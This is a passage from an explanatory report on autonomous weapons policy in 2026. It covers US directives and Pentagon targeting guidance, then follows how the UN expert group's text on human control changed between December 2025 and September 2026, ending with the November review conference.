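The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun may therefore count as supervised even if nobody can stop its first shot, provided that someone can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. In the comparison above, this is closer to stopping the gun after it has fired than to a veto.

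On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the update should ensure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the same 90-day deadline, which fell on 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive.

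In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the guidance, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes it. In it, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". This extends the argument for machine-speed weapons to targeting in general, whereas the 2012 exemption covered only a ship or base under attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The guidance also includes a warning about serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it isn't a directive that authorises any weapon.

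The critics are mainly worried about testing. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy manipulates autonomous weapons into killing friendly forces or civilians. In the earlier calculation, an enemy who knows a weapon's criteria can deliberately raise $r$, and hasty testing is unlikely to reveal how. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, addresses a more basic problem, the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. He wants the directive's definitions updated rather than replaced.

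Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate's defence bill would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents. But it doesn't define the required judgement, so a three-second approval might be enough.

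### What changed between the December draft and the September text

The international talks on autonomous weapons are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to ensure it.

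Most of the items on that list are limits set in advance. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own. They should keep it within a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio link could comply by carrying a timer. The draft sensibly gives no number of seconds for "timely", because a number that suits a drone on a ten-hour patrol would be meaningless for Trophy.

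Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each engagement or be able to veto it. The draft is therefore compatible with automatic defence against a grenade or a fast missile, if states accept the limits. It separately forbids using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut from the final text and blames Russia and the United States in particular for weakening it.

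| | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law human control should uphold | International law, in particular the laws of war | The laws of war |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word used | Added to a later draft, then deleted |
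| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Included | Apparently kept |
| Timely deactivation | Included | Apparently kept |

The last two rows are an inference. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed both among the contents of paragraph 36, on human control, and urged states to retain them. The organisation did not include them when it later named what had been lost. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

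When the decision window is short, the deletions about design and predictability matter most. If nobody can intervene during an engagement, control depends on decisions made in the factory and on knowing how the weapon will behave. The final text keeps part of this idea, since in den Bosch said it still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a state could more easily argue that its engineers have no duties under the text.

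A small change in wording could also matter. In the December draft, "human" comes before "judgement and control" and so covers both. By September, in den Bosch and the Turkish delegation were both speaking of "control and human judgment", which leaves open who or what does the controlling. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both words.

Glavcom, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations got these changes in about 15 hours on the last day, with roughly ten lawyers each. It also reports a change that Human Rights Watch doesn't mention, the removal of a rule that a person must check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The December draft had no such rule for individual targets. It called only for a human to assess the legal obligations, with particular attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.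 Either a later draft went further, or the Post's three sources described this passage loosely. A duty to check every target would have been a small burden in a planned air campaign, but without an exception for urgent defence it would have made Trophy illegal.

The definition of the weapons may have widened. According to a United Nations machine transcript from the last day, in den Bosch recorded that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A Phalanx in manual mode would therefore seem to be covered, because it can still engage by itself once someone changes the mode. He also explained that a weapon is still covered when someone chooses the category of targets but the weapon picks the objects within it. A drone told to look for trucks would therefore be covered, while one locked onto a single truck probably would not.

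### Türkiye's reading and the November decision

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond the existing laws of war. The delegate added that nobody should read them "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a person authorised beforehand.

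Türkiye's reading is correct about what is possible in a third of a second, and the December draft didn't demand constant control either. But the reading would apply equally outside urgent defence, for example to a drone that searches for vehicles all afternoon, where constant control is often possible and an army merely prefers to do without it. Russia's position leaves even more room. It agrees that human control is important, but wants each state to choose the form and method for itself. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

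By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, more than half of its 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority isn't enough. At the review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters.

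The conference agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend what legal force it should have, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Any member of the convention can still block the result in 2028.
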